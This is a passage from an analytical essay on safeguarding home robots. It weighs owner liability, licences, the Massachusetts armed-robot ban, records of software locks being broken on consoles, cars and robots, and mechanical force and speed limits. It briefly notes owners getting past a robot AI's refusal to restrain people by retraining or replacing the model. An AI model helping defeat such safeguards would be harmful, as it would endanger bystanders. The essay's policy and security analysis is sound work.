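The hardest objection to owner control is that other people may get hurt. Doctorow admitted in 2011 that some programs would frighten even him. The following year he discussed people writing their own software for self-driving cars. He argued that locks won't stop people determined to cause mayhem, and that cars should drive defensively because a car that is safe only when every other car behaves well is badly designed. He also warned that if the state certifies the software in cars because they share the roads, it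 may go on to certify the software in personal computers because they share the internet.

The first reply overlooks owners who mean no harm and would give up at a modest obstacle. Defensive design helps when the other party is a machine that engineers can improve, but they can't make a guest's wrist withstand 900 newtons. The worry about precedent is more serious, though Doctorow allows that aircraft and nuclear plants may already be so heavily regulated that controlling their software would not set a precedent. Stewart Brand's summary of a 2012 talk on the same theme adds "probably self-driving cars" to the machines that the authorities should control, but Doctorow's published notes don't go that far.

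Another reply is to hold the owner responsible. The Texas law shields makers from liability for injuries that result from an owner's modifications, and the repair groups' template has a similar rule for damage to equipment during repairs. This addresses the maker's fear of lawsuits, but it leaves an injured visitor with a claim against an owner who may have no money, and it applies only after someone is hurt.

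Doctorow acknowledges that owners can use their control against the people who use their machines. A school district near Philadelphia gave students laptops with hidden surveillance software and photographed them thousands of times, at home as well as at school. The district owned the laptops, so giving the owner full control would not have protected the students. Doctorow suggests letting a user suspend the owner's system, start a trusted one from a memory stick, and return the computer unchanged. That could work in an internet café, but not for a visitor who walks past a robot in a hallway and has no access to its controls. Doctorow says he has no solution to the wider conflict between owners and users. To protect the visitor, the force cap would have to hold whether the maker or the owner had the keys.

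## The case for putting safeguards outside the robot's software

On the third view, the argument over locking or opening robots is about the wrong thing, because safeguards can be put outside the robot's software. The maker can build some limits into the machine itself, such as a motor too weak to press with more than 100 newtons, which protects a visitor's wrist no matter who controls the software. The maker can also run the model that refuses harmful requests on its own server, where the owner can't edit it. Lawmakers can forbid an act, such as using a robot to hold someone down, and punish whoever does it, much as they already punish people who remove emissions controls from cars.

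Rules on conduct are the least like an ordinary safeguard, because they leave the robot as capable of harm as before and, at most, change how the owner behaves.

### Making owners answer for their changes

In *Open Robotics*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2011) calls a robot closed if it has a set function, runs only proprietary software and can't be physically altered by its owner. An open robot has no fixed use, runs other people's programs and accepts new parts. Calo expects open robots to improve faster, as personal computers did, because outsiders can invent uses for them.

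US courts largely shielded computer makers from lawsuits over faulty software that only cost people money, but that protection doesn't cover physical injuries, which robots can cause. Calo feared that makers would sell only closed robots if they could be sued whenever a modified one hurt somebody. They might also restrict owners more than is good for society, since the owner benefits from a new use while the maker risks the lawsuit.

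Calo therefore asks Congress to bar lawsuits against makers of open robots when an injury results from the use the owner chose, non-proprietary software the owner ran, or the owner's changes to the hardware. If a robot running a third party's gardening program breaks a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the maker. Nor could anyone sue the maker merely because someone could add a weapon to the robot. Calo models this immunity on a 2005 law that protects gun makers from most lawsuits over what people do with guns, and a 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post.

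The protection would have limits. Calo had already objected in a 2009 blog post, *Robotics & The Law*, to reports that he wanted total immunity. The maker would still be liable if the robot was unmodified and running the maker's own software, or if negligent design caused all the damage. Congress could also end the immunity once the industry matured.

Suppose the home robot's owner raises the force cap to 900 newtons and the robot breaks a guest's wrist. The guest could sue the owner but not the maker. If instead the owner had changed only the walking program and an arm motor then failed, the guest would have to show that the problem clearly came from the maker's design. Calo accepts that this will sometimes be hard to prove. The robot's record of software changes would help.

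Under Calo's scheme, owners would have to pay for the harm they cause, and injured people would enforce this through the courts. Because many owners couldn't afford to pay, he suggests encouraging or requiring them to buy insurance. The amount of cover would depend on the robot's strength, mobility and autonomy, what the owner uses it for, and whether children or strangers are likely to be near it. He acknowledges that an owner could buy minimal cover and add a dangerous part later.

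He was also optimistic that home robots could do little damage. The robots then on sale that he cited included a Roomba vacuum cleaner weighing 8.3 pounds (3.8 kg). The 60 kg home robot is about sixteen times as heavy and has arms, so premiums would be higher and owners would be more tempted to go without insurance.

The liability shield in Texas's repair law is a narrower rule of this kind. It removes one of the makers' reasons for locking the force cap, but it doesn't stop the owner from raising the cap.

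### A licence that forbids some uses

Diana Cooper, then a law student at the University of Ottawa, wanted to keep robots modifiable while ruling out particular uses. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes her draft Ethical Robot License, which would divide liability between makers and users. It would forbid people to use a robot as a weapon or modify it into one, to give it self-defence capabilities, or to make it carry out certain police functions, including surveillance and interrogation. Designers would have to keep personal data collection off until the user agreed to it. People would also register their work in a central database and update the entry as they modified it.

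This licence would let an owner rewrite the home robot's walking program if they registered the change, but would forbid them from teaching the robot to fight burglars. Whoever issued the licence would presumably have to enforce it by discovering the breach and going to court. The database would help only with owners honest enough to register their changes. Robohub reports that Cooper agreed the licence would not stop people from doing what it forbids.

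A licence can still matter to the software's developers. Cooper (2014), in *An exploration of innovation in open licensing for robotics*, argues that giving later users very broad permissions may cause legal and ethical problems for the original developers. A company that wants to share its code but not be involved with armed robots could use a restrictive licence to prohibit that use and to withdraw permission from a customer who ignored the restriction.

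Her draft was unfinished in 2013, but the same approach has since spread in AI. The Conversation's *AI* describes OpenRAIL licences, which developers use to share AI systems publicly while trying to prevent misuse. Many free-software developers still dislike restrictions on use. At Cooper's panel, the technologist Brad Templeton pointed out how much open-source communities value the freedom to use and modify technology. When the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke released an ethical software licence in 2019, it stirred up "a minor hornets' nest" (Brock 2019).

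### An armed robot in an art gallery

Weapons are the clearest test of rules on conduct, because robot makers have asked for such rules. In 2021, the New York art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot in a Brooklyn gallery and let people fire it using their phones. The Art Newspaper reported that the group wanted to draw attention to the robot's military capabilities. A Digital Trends journalist steered the robot around the gallery from thousands of miles away and wrote about it in *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*.

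Boston Dynamics condemned any portrayal of its technology that "promotes violence, harm or intimidation". According to Vice, it did so before the public knew what MSCHF's project was. Defector reports that MSCHF claimed the company had offered it two free robots if it would disarm Spot. The event went ahead and ended with Spot malfunctioning, according to The Conversation.

Secure boot would not have prevented this. Someone can bolt a gun with its own trigger and radio to a robot's back without changing a byte of the robot's software. At the next start, every digest would match and every signature would be valid.

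### What the makers promised

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed an open letter, published by ANYbotics as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

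On technical measures, the signers promise only to "explore the development of technological features" that could reduce the risk. They do not commit to a lock, a weapon detector or a deadline. Open Robotics, one of the signers, could hardly have promised a lock, because anyone can change ROS, the software it develops. In a Robohub post with the same title as the letter, Open Robotics said the letter put into writing policies it had always had.

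The pledge binds the makers but places no enforceable obligation on owners. A review of intended uses can identify a buyer who admits to wanting an armed robot, but it misses one who lies, changes plans or buys second-hand. The signers acknowledged that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. According to The Robot Report, Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said that the public needed a policy that "prohibits bad actors from misusing it".

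As of July 2026, the pledge had no legal force and had not ended the trade in armed robots. The law firm Mintz, in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), cites the pledge as a sign that the industry recognises the danger, but notes that others in the US are selling robots with flamethrowers and mounting machine guns on robot dogs.

### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts legislators first introduced a ban on armed robots in 2023. The 2026 version, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, would ban knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robot equipped with a weapon. A first offender would have to serve at least 18 months, and a fourth conviction would bring 10 to 15 years in prison. The bill would also ban using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain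 them. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue, and would recover their legal fees if they won.

There are exceptions for the US defence department, the state's National Guard, and police work such as bomb disposal. The state attorney general could grant waivers for education and entertainment, so a group like MSCHF could ask for permission first. Waivers could also cover developing technology to detect or prevent the unauthorised arming of robots, the kind of feature the makers promised to explore.

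*Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Boston Dynamics supports the bill and sent a lawyer to testify for it. The company has a commercial interest as well as a safety one, since it says the law would "bring stability to an emerging market". A ban leaves enforcement to police, prosecutors and victims.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026. The bill then went to the Senate's budget committee, where LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still listed it in early September. In July, the Senate passed a large economic development bill that included a similar ban. Legislators still had to reconcile that bill with a different House version, and the governor had to sign it, according to The Reading Post's *Senator Lewis and Mass. Senate Pass Major Economic Development Legislation*. New rules let legislators take up such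 compromises after the traditional July 31 deadline, according to Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*.

A large legislative majority does not guarantee that a bill will become law. Mintz recounts that both chambers of California's legislature unanimously approved a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it would have limited potentially beneficial police uses of robots. New York legislators have also proposed a ban.

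### Why a ban can cover what no lock foresaw

The designer of a software lock has to decide in advance what the robot will check. Signatures protect only the files on a list, so they don't stop an owner from mounting a gun on the robot's back. A weapon detector would need to recognise paintball guns, flamethrowers and weapons that don't exist yet, and the owner could also try to remove it.

The Massachusetts bill instead defines a weapon by its purpose, as anything designed to kill, injure or incapacitate people, or to threaten them with such harm. The definition lists examples from firearms to lasers but isn't limited to them, so a judge can apply it to a device that didn't exist when the legislature voted.

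The clause on physical restraint works the same way. The home robot's AI model should refuse to hold a person down. An owner might get around that refusal by retraining the model, replacing it, or controlling the arms remotely. The maker would have to anticipate each of these routes, but the law applies to all of them because it is written in terms of the result.

The general wording that gives the bill this flexibility also leaves people unsure what is legal. A kitchen knife is designed to cut food, so a home robot holding one to chop onions probably isn't armed under the bill. If its owner uses the robot to threaten a neighbour with the knife, the clause on threats may apply. A paintball gun is harder to classify, because its makers design it to hit people but not to injure them.

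### Only people who can be found

A penalty deters people only to the extent that they expect to receive it. If an owner who arms a robot in a garage has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught, the minimum of 18 months amounts to an average of five or six days. MSCHF, which advertised its project and invited the press, would have been easy to prosecute under such a law. But someone who launches an armed drone from a car park and drives away may never be identified, and a victim can't sue an unknown person.

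Legitimate owners are easier to trace than remote attackers. The maker may have the buyer's name and address and the robot's serial number from the sale, though these records become less useful each time the robot changes hands. Banning the possession of armed robots as well as their use lets police seize one before it hurts anyone, if they learn of it.

The approach suits weapons better than the force cap. People rarely mount a gun on a robot unknowingly, and the gun is usually visible. An owner who raises the cap to lift a heavy pot means no harm, and the robot looks the same afterwards. The Massachusetts bill wouldn't apply, because stronger arms aren't a weapon unless someone designed them to hurt people. Enforcing a law against raising the cap would require inspectors to visit homes with force gauges, or robots to report their own settings.

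### Replies from both sides

Supporters of locking owners out can argue that punishment comes too late for the guest with the broken wrist. The opening post in a robotics forum discussion, *MSCHF mounted a remote-control paintball gun to Spot*, argues that powerful outdoor robots are so easy to misuse as weapons that they need additional systems to prevent it. Makers can add that a lock works even on owners who don't know the law. These are good reasons to use a lock where possible, as with the force cap. For weapons, no signatory of the 2022 letter committed to a lock, so for now the choice is mostly between a ban and no safeguard.

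Supporters of owner control have less reason to oppose a ban on arming robots than a software lock, because the ban leaves the software open to everyone who isn't arming a robot. They would worry more about a law so broad that it punished harmless tinkering. Some civil-liberties campaigners favour a ban, including the ACLU of Massachusetts, which backed the bill as first filed and called armed robots "an unacceptable threat to our safety and basic rights".

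John Gaskey, the only member of the Massachusetts House to vote against the bill, told the Daily Hampshire Gazette that it would make criminals of "law-abiding citizens", such as farmers who spray fields from drones. His example looks weak, since a crop sprayer isn't designed to injure people. A stronger objection is that the clause on restraint has no exception for care. An owner whose robot held a confused grandparent back from the top of the stairs could face the same charge as one who used a robot to pin down a visitor.

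## How long software locks hold against owners

Falcarin and colleagues expected that no software would stay intact for long on a machine in an attacker's possession, and Doctorow predicted that locks on devices would fail as copy protection did. No track record could refute the claim that every lock eventually fails, because a lock that has held for twelve years may fail in the thirteenth. For the home robot, it matters more whether the lock on the force cap lasts as long as people use the robot, and how many owners can bypass the lock once one person has done so.

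### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Game consoles are a good test of software locks, because their makers try hard to lock owners out and many owners want to get in. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Microsoft security engineer Chen (2019) said that people had modified every console to play pirated games except the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4, both then almost six years old.

The Xbox One's lock, start-up code fixed in its chip, held for a little over twelve years. The console went on sale in November 2013, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, and the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break of that code in March 2026. The break allows unsigned software to run at every level of the console, according to Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). No update can fix the flaw. But Pure Xbox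 reports that the break works only on the 2013 model, not on the later One S and One X, and requires several hardware modifications that few owners would want to attempt.

Heavy investment explains part of this record. Microsoft and the chip maker AMD built a custom chip for the console, and Chen's team assumed that an attacker could tamper with anything the chip read from storage or working memory. The abstract of Gaasedelen's 2026 RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One*, describes several layers of software, each with its own signatures and with keys that change between versions. Breaking one version therefore didn't let anyone run the next. Only the fixed start-up code lacked this protection, and Microsoft kept it small. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts it at about 19 kilobytes of instructions, which Microsoft reviewed heavily.

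Later chip revisions can't fully explain why the original chips held for twelve years. According to a commenter on Hacker News, Gaasedelen said in a presentation that later versions have more protections, including one that Microsoft hadn't finished debugging when the first units shipped. Those protections may have kept the newer models closed, but Microsoft couldn't revise the chips in consoles it had already sold. At most, the revisions made the old model a less attractive target, because a break would open a shrinking share of all consoles.

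Microsoft also gave owners an official way to run home-made software on the Xbox One. Anyone can register a developer account and start the console in a separate mode, which another Hacker News commenter recalls a Microsoft developer describing as a deliberate deterrent. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* explains that the first Xbox instead had a single lock meant to keep out Linux, unlicensed programs and copied games, which gave three groups of attackers the same target. A third Hacker News commenter attributes the Xbox One's record to a lack of interest, saying nobody cared enough to attack it because pirates and cheaters could go elsewhere.

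These are forum comments, and one console can't show how much each cause contributed. But lack of interest doesn't fully explain why the lock lasted, because it was hard to break even for someone who badly wanted to. Semiconductor Engineering describes deep study of the system, custom equipment and automated trials with millions of restarts, and judges that repeating the work is far beyond most development teams. Still, the published break came from one researcher, so a more popular target might have been broken years earlier.

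A lock that holds for twelve years would be enough for a home robot that people use for ten. However, Microsoft could spread the cost of a custom chip over the sales of a mass-market console. A robot maker with 100,000 customers would more likely buy a standard computer, and its robots would share any weakness that researchers have found in other products built on that computer.

### A car computer that fell for about $100

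In August 2023, doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher, Oleg Drokin, announced that they had broken into the computer that runs the touch screen, navigation and entertainment in newer Teslas. One of the students, Christian Werling, said in *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features* that the attack required about $100 of additional hardware and some background in electronic engineering.

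That price leaves out years of earlier research on other products, which made up much of the work of breaking Tesla's lock. Tom's Hardware's *Unpatchable AMD Chip Flaw Unlocks Paid Tesla Feature Upgrades* reports that the team used a known flaw in AMD processors and that two of its members had helped discover the original attack.

The researchers' changes survived restarts and updates. Tesla could stop the attack only by replacing hardware in the cars, according to The Independent's *Hackers crack Tesla software to get free features*. The break reached some functions and not others:

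- The researchers confirmed that they could switch on the heated steering wheel and rear seats, a $300 option on some 2021 cars.
- They could read private data, including contacts, calendar entries and recent locations.
- They extracted the key that identifies an individual car to Tesla's network. Tom's Hardware suggests that a car written off after a crash might use this to regain access to Tesla's fast chargers.
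- They told Tom's Hardware that some paid upgrades were out of reach. The article lists a $2,000 acceleration boost and the $15,000 Full Self-Driving package among Tesla's options, but reports a confirmed unlock only for the heating.
- They thought that the break could enable Full Self-Driving, even in regions where Tesla didn't offer it, but said that this needed more work, according to Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*.

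The team defeated a lock on a paid extra, not a limit on how the car drives. Whether the first kind of break leads to the second depends on where the maker puts the limit. If the home robot's force cap and music player run on the same computer, an owner who breaks into the music player may also be able to remove the force cap.

### Robots with weak locks or none

The longest public record of software locks on consumer robots comes from robot vacuum cleaners. Valetudo is free software that lets a vacuum work without its maker's servers, and it runs only on models that the researcher Dennis Giese has found a way to unlock. Valetudo's *Supported Robots* lists at least 16 models with secure boot and eight without. Owners can unlock most of the 16 with cheap parts and little disassembly. Three of the 16 gained secure boot only in a later software version.

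These figures don't measure how often secure boot fails, because the list includes only models whose locks have been broken. The Dreame L20 Ultra vacuum comes in two versions that look identical, and owners can unlock only one of them. Valetudo also says that makers usually fix a flaw soon after it becomes public, which makes newer models harder or sometimes impossible to unlock.

A fix may not reach every machine. Notes on a 2021 talk by yduf, in *Roomba like Robots*, record that the vacuum maker Roborock fixed one flaw from 2017 with an update the following year. It fixed two later flaws, from 2019 and 2020, only in newly made machines or new models, so vacuums that people had already bought kept them. Owners who want to keep a flaw can also try to avoid installing the update that fixes it.

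Some makers hardly tried to keep owners out. The $300 iLife A11 vacuum had no password on administrator access. One engineer stopped his A11 from reporting to its maker and later found that it would not start. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* recounts how he discovered a remote shutdown command from the maker in its logs, reversed it and got the vacuum working again.

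Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found similar gaps in three other consumer robots: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and a HOBOT window cleaner. The lawnmower gave full administrator access without a password. The exoskeleton's updates were unsigned, and the window cleaner accepted new firmware data without checking for a signature. Unsigned updates are more serious on an exoskeleton than on a vacuum because the exoskeleton's motors move a person's legs. The researchers tried to report the flaws to all three makers, and Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing such reports.

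Robot dogs differ widely in how well their software is locked. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, found that unprotected development ports on Unitree's Go2 let them copy the robot's complete firmware and modify it freely. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of six makers' robots, reports a publicly known default password on Xiaomi's CyberDog, although Xiaomi designed that robot for developers and made its software open. The survey treats Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark, with signed firmware checks and a different encryption key in each robot. Because the survey bases its ratings on makers' documents, published analyses and disclosed flaws, Spot's good rating is weaker evidence than twelve years of attempts to break into a console.

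The most detailed public study of a humanoid is *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), which examines Unitree's G1. It describes the G1's security as probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot. Two layers of encryption protect the robot's settings files. One failed because every G1 uses the same key. The other depends on each robot's hardware, and Mayoral-Vilches could not fully break it by studying the software.

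But encrypting the settings files may do little if the owner can replace the program that reads them, and the G1 looked weaker on that point. Mayoral-Vilches describes its secure boot as limited and notes that the robot lacks a hardware security module, a separate protected chip for keys. Several other important chips had no packaging that would show tampering.

Several of these robots shipped without a working lock, so the claim that every lock is eventually broken is hardly relevant to them.

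### When a lock deters

Three amounts largely determine whether owners defeat a lock. The first is the one-off cost of finding a way past it. The second is the cost of using that method on each further machine, including parts, labour and the risk of ruining the robot. The third is what the change is worth to an owner. If *F* is the first cost, *c* the cost per machine, *V* the value to each owner and *N* the number of owners for whom *V* exceeds *c*, then together they gain enough to pay for the first break when

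*N* × (*V* − *c*) > *F*.

In the earlier example, 5,000 owners would raise the force cap if it were a menu option. Suppose that 4,000 of them would pay up to $50 for the change, 900 up to $300, and 100 up to $2,000. All the amounts here are invented. The table compares four locks.

| First break | Cost per machine | Owners who would use it | Their total gain before paying for the first break | Worth paying for? |
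|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $10 | 5,000 | $620,000 | Yes |
| $500,000 | $10 | 5,000 | $620,000 | Yes |
| $50,000 | $500 | 100 | $150,000 | Yes |
| $500,000 | $500 | 100 | $150,000 | No |

Raising the cost of copying a break to $500 per machine stops 4,900 of the 5,000 owners, even when the first break is cheap. At the injury rate assumed earlier, 1 per 1,000 altered robots each year, expected injuries then fall from five a year to one every ten years, provided the remaining 100 owners are no more dangerous than the rest. Making the first break ten times as expensive protects no robots if everyone can then copy it for $10.

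The model assumes somebody can collect money from all the owners who benefit, which would be difficult in practice. It also leaves out people who pay the first cost for their own reasons. The Berlin team and Gaasedelen presented their work at security conferences, and Gaasedelen treats the word "unhackable" as a challenge in the talk's abstract. Once someone like this publishes a method, owners face only the cost per machine. Under the most expensive lock in the table, 100 owners would then use the method after all.

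A maker should therefore worry most about breaks that are easy to repeat. If every robot shares a key, as in the weaker layer of the G1's encryption, a single discovery works on all of them. Separate keys can force an attacker to repeat at least part of the work for each robot. The original Xbox One's security has been completely broken, but each further console still needs difficult modifications, so the break may never be widely used.

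The maker can also give people less reason to break the lock. If the home robot came with a developer mode that let owners write new walking programs but kept the 100-newton cap, hobbyists would have less reason to help the people who want the cap gone. In the Tesla case, by contrast, locking paid features gives owners a financial reason to break the lock. An owner has little reason to pay a specialist for hours of work to unlock a $300 heating option, but $15,000 software would justify a great deal of effort if someone could show that the same break unlocked it.

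### Whether AI has lowered the first cost

AI has made it faster to find flaws in robot software, although the best measurement on consumer robots is rough. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI system, CAI, only the product names of a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Human operators guided CAI, which helped find 38 flaws in about 7 hours. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, nearly five times as long.

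Their paper also says such discoveries would previously have taken months, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 33 hours. The times are approximate and did not come from a controlled comparison. A separate human team obtained similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. Most of the researchers work for or with Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, so they have an interest in reporting a large effect.

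Many of the 38 flaws also concern online accounts, wireless connections or privacy, which matter more to a stranger attacking the robot than to an owner with physical access. The robots were weakly protected, so the study shows that AI can quickly find a missing signature check but doesn't measure how long AI would need to get past a working one. AI systems have improved since the study appeared in March 2026, so its figures probably understate what an attacker can do with software now.

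The two hardware breaks described above can't be used to measure the effect of AI. Semiconductor Engineering's account of the Xbox One work doesn't mention AI, and the Tesla result dates from 2023. AI could plausibly help with tasks such as reading extracted software, writing test programs or analysing measurements, but somebody still has to buy the equipment, open the machine and run the trials.

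This suggests that AI reduces the cost of the first break more than the cost per machine. In the table, cutting the most expensive first break from $500,000 to $100,000 would make it worth paying for, because 100 owners together gain $150,000. Each owner would still pay $500 to alter a robot. AI does much more to weaken a lock that relies on nobody having the skill to study its software, since it supplies that skill to anyone.

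Makers can use the same AI systems to look for flaws before they sell a robot, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend. This helps least with the code fixed in the chip. Makers can correct the rest of the software for years, but the fixed code in a robot sold in 2026 has to withstand whatever AI systems its owner can use in 2036.

### Records that an owner can't reset

If the lock on the force cap may fail, the maker can try to ensure that changing the cap at least leaves a permanent mark. One-way fuses, like those that hold the digest of the maker's keys, can make this mark. Samsung's phones have such a fuse, the Knox warranty bit, which records that a phone has started unofficial software.

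If the owner of the home robot installs their own software, the fixed code could detect at the next start that the maker's signature is missing. It would ask the owner to confirm, then burn the fuse, and only then start the new software. The fuse would stay at 1 even if the owner later reinstalled the maker's version. A repairer or second-hand buyer who reads the fuse would learn that the robot has at some point run software that the maker didn't approve.

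A single fuse can record that an owner changed something, but not what. Lowering the force cap to 60 newtons for a toddler's visit leaves the same mark as raising it to 900. The robot's log of changes could supply the details, but it needs more space than fuses offer, so it would have to sit in ordinary storage, where an owner who controls the software can edit it.

The maker could combine the record with the fuses by storing in each entry a digest of the entry before it and burning a fuse for each entry. If the record lists seven changes but eight fuses have burned, somebody has deleted an entry. If somebody edits the third entry, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. A skilled owner could edit the third entry and recalculate every later digest, so that the digests matched and the number of entries still equaled the number of burned fuses. To detect this, the maker would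 need to keep a copy of the latest digest somewhere else, or have a protected chip sign each entry with a key that the owner's software can't use.

The fuse should reliably record owners who use the official route, but it may miss those who break in, because software has to burn the fuse. An owner who gains control before that step, through a break as deep as the one on the original Xbox One, might start altered software and leave the fuse unburned. An owner could also fit a different main computer with an unburned fuse before selling the robot. The maker could prevent this by having the arms accept only the original computer, but that would be parts pairing, which repairers object to.

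Physical seals have a similar weakness, because they show only whether the casing has been opened. According to Valetudo, owners can take over the software on most of the vacuums it supports without breaking any warranty seals. An inspector would also need to read the home robot's fuse without relying on software the owner may have changed, since altered software could report a 0 whatever the fuse contains. The fixed start-up code could display the fuse's value, much as an unlocked Android phone displays its warning before the system starts.

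A permanent mark can deter some owners even if the robot has no lock. Suppose buyers pay $150 less for a used robot with a burned fuse. In the earlier example, the cost of a $10 change rises to $160 for anyone who plans to sell. The 4,000 owners who value the change at $50 would leave the cap alone, and the other 1,000 would still raise it. The mark would not deter an owner who plans to keep the robot until it wears out.

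## Limits built into motors, mechanics and separate safety circuits

Defeating every software lock on the home robot leaves its motors, gears and mass unchanged. If the robot is physically unable to push hard or move fast, no program can make it do so. Engineers call it inherently safe design when the designer leaves out the ability to cause harm instead of adding something to prevent it.

Physical limits suit some of the robot's six safety properties better than others. Mechanical parts can cap force and speed, and a switch can stop the motors. A stair gate can replace the map that keeps the robot away from the stairs. But mechanical parts cannot recognise a harmful request, so a weak arm can reduce the damage from such a request but cannot stop the robot from obeying it.

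### Motors, springs, gears and brakes

A maker can cap an arm's force by fitting a motor too weak to exceed the cap, but the motor also has to hold up the arm. Suppose each of the home robot's arms weighs 10 kg. When an arm is stretched out horizontally, its weight acts about halfway along it, so keeping it level takes the equivalent of 49 newtons at the hand. A shoulder motor that can exert 100 newtons at the hand can therefore lift only about 5 kg. When the motor pushes down, the arm's weight adds to its force, and the hand presses with 149 newtons. To keep the downward force to 100 newtons, the maker would need a motor that could hold up little more than the arm itself.

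A spring that carries the arm's weight, like those in some desk lamps, solves most of this problem. The motor then lifts only the load, so a motor that can exert at most 100 newtons at the hand can lift about 10 kg and can't press down any harder than that. But the motor's limit is on turning force, so the same shoulder motor can push with 200 newtons at the elbow, halfway along the arm. The maker has to choose the motor based on the point and posture where the arm can push hardest.

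Gears can cap a robot's speed. If a motor turns at most 3,000 times a minute and the gears divide that by 240, the hand at the end of a 60 cm arm moves at just under 0.8 metres per second. When the elbow and shoulder turn together, their speeds add up, so the limit has to account for all the joints moving at once. The same gears also multiply the motor's force, which is another reason to start with a small motor. Both the force and speed limits have to be based on the most the motor can produce under any software, which can be well above its rating for continuous use.

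Brakes can hold the arm still when the power fails. An electromagnet holds each brake open against a spring, so when the electricity stops, the spring closes the brake and locks the joint. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition requires an arm to stay in a safe position during a power failure. But if the arm has pinned someone against a wall, a closed brake keeps them there, so people also need a way to release the brake by hand.

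### How hard a moving arm hits

A weak motor limits how hard the arm can push, but not how hard it can hit, because much of the force in a collision comes from the mass already moving. Switching off the motor at the moment of impact hardly changes that force.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, contains a method for calculating this force. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain the derivation and report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes the method unchanged. The method treats the robot as a mass *m*<sub>R</sub>, the body part it hits as a mass *m*<sub>H</sub>, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*.

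The robot arrives at speed *v* and compresses the spring until both masses are moving at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment. Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is *m*<sub>R</sub>*v* / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>), and the kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is ½*μv*², where

*μ* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>).

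Engineers call *μ* the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring pushing back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k* of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

*F* = *v* × √(*μk*).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the specification's chest values as a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 140 newtons for sustained pressure. Zanella and colleagues explain that the limit is at least twice as high, or about 280 newtons, for contact lasting less than half a second. The specification's estimate of a robot's effective mass is half its moving mass plus the full mass of its load, so the home robot's empty 10 kg arm counts as 5 kg.

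The reduced mass is then 5 × 40 / 45, or 4.44 kg. Multiplying by 25,000 newtons per metre and taking the square root gives 333, so each metre per second of speed produces 333 newtons of peak force. The table shows the results in newtons for an empty hand and three variations.

| Speed at impact | Empty hand | Empty hand, person against a wall | Carrying a 5 kg pot | Empty hand with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
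| 0.5 m/s | 167 | 177 | 224 | 118 |
| 0.8 m/s | 267 | 283 | 358 | 189 |
| 1.5 m/s | 500 | 530 | 671 | 354 |

A person against a wall can't recoil, so the calculation treats their mass as infinite. Zanella and colleagues recommend this for anyone who is trapped, a case that the specification's formula leaves out. The padding in the last column is as soft as the chest, so it halves the combined stiffness and divides the force by the square root of two.

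With these figures, the force peaks about 20 milliseconds after contact, which leaves software little time to reduce it. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), robots that stop when they detect a contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak by much. To keep that peak low, the arm must be light or already moving slowly when it hits someone.

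### Losing a software cap safely

Suppose the maker's software caps the hand's speed at 0.5 metres per second and the gears cap it at 0.8. An owner who removes the software cap raises the force of a blow to the chest from 167 to 267 newtons, which is still under the 280-newton limit. If the gears allowed 1.5 metres per second, removing the software cap would raise the force to 500 newtons. With the slower gears, the maker can leave the software cap unlocked, at least for an empty arm striking someone who is free to move.

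The margin is small, though. At 0.8 metres per second, a person against a wall receives slightly more force than the limit allows, and the 5 kg pot raises the force well above it. To keep the force within the limit with the pot as well, a maker would have to choose gears that hold the hand to about 0.6 metres per second. Padding on the arm wouldn't help if the pot struck first.

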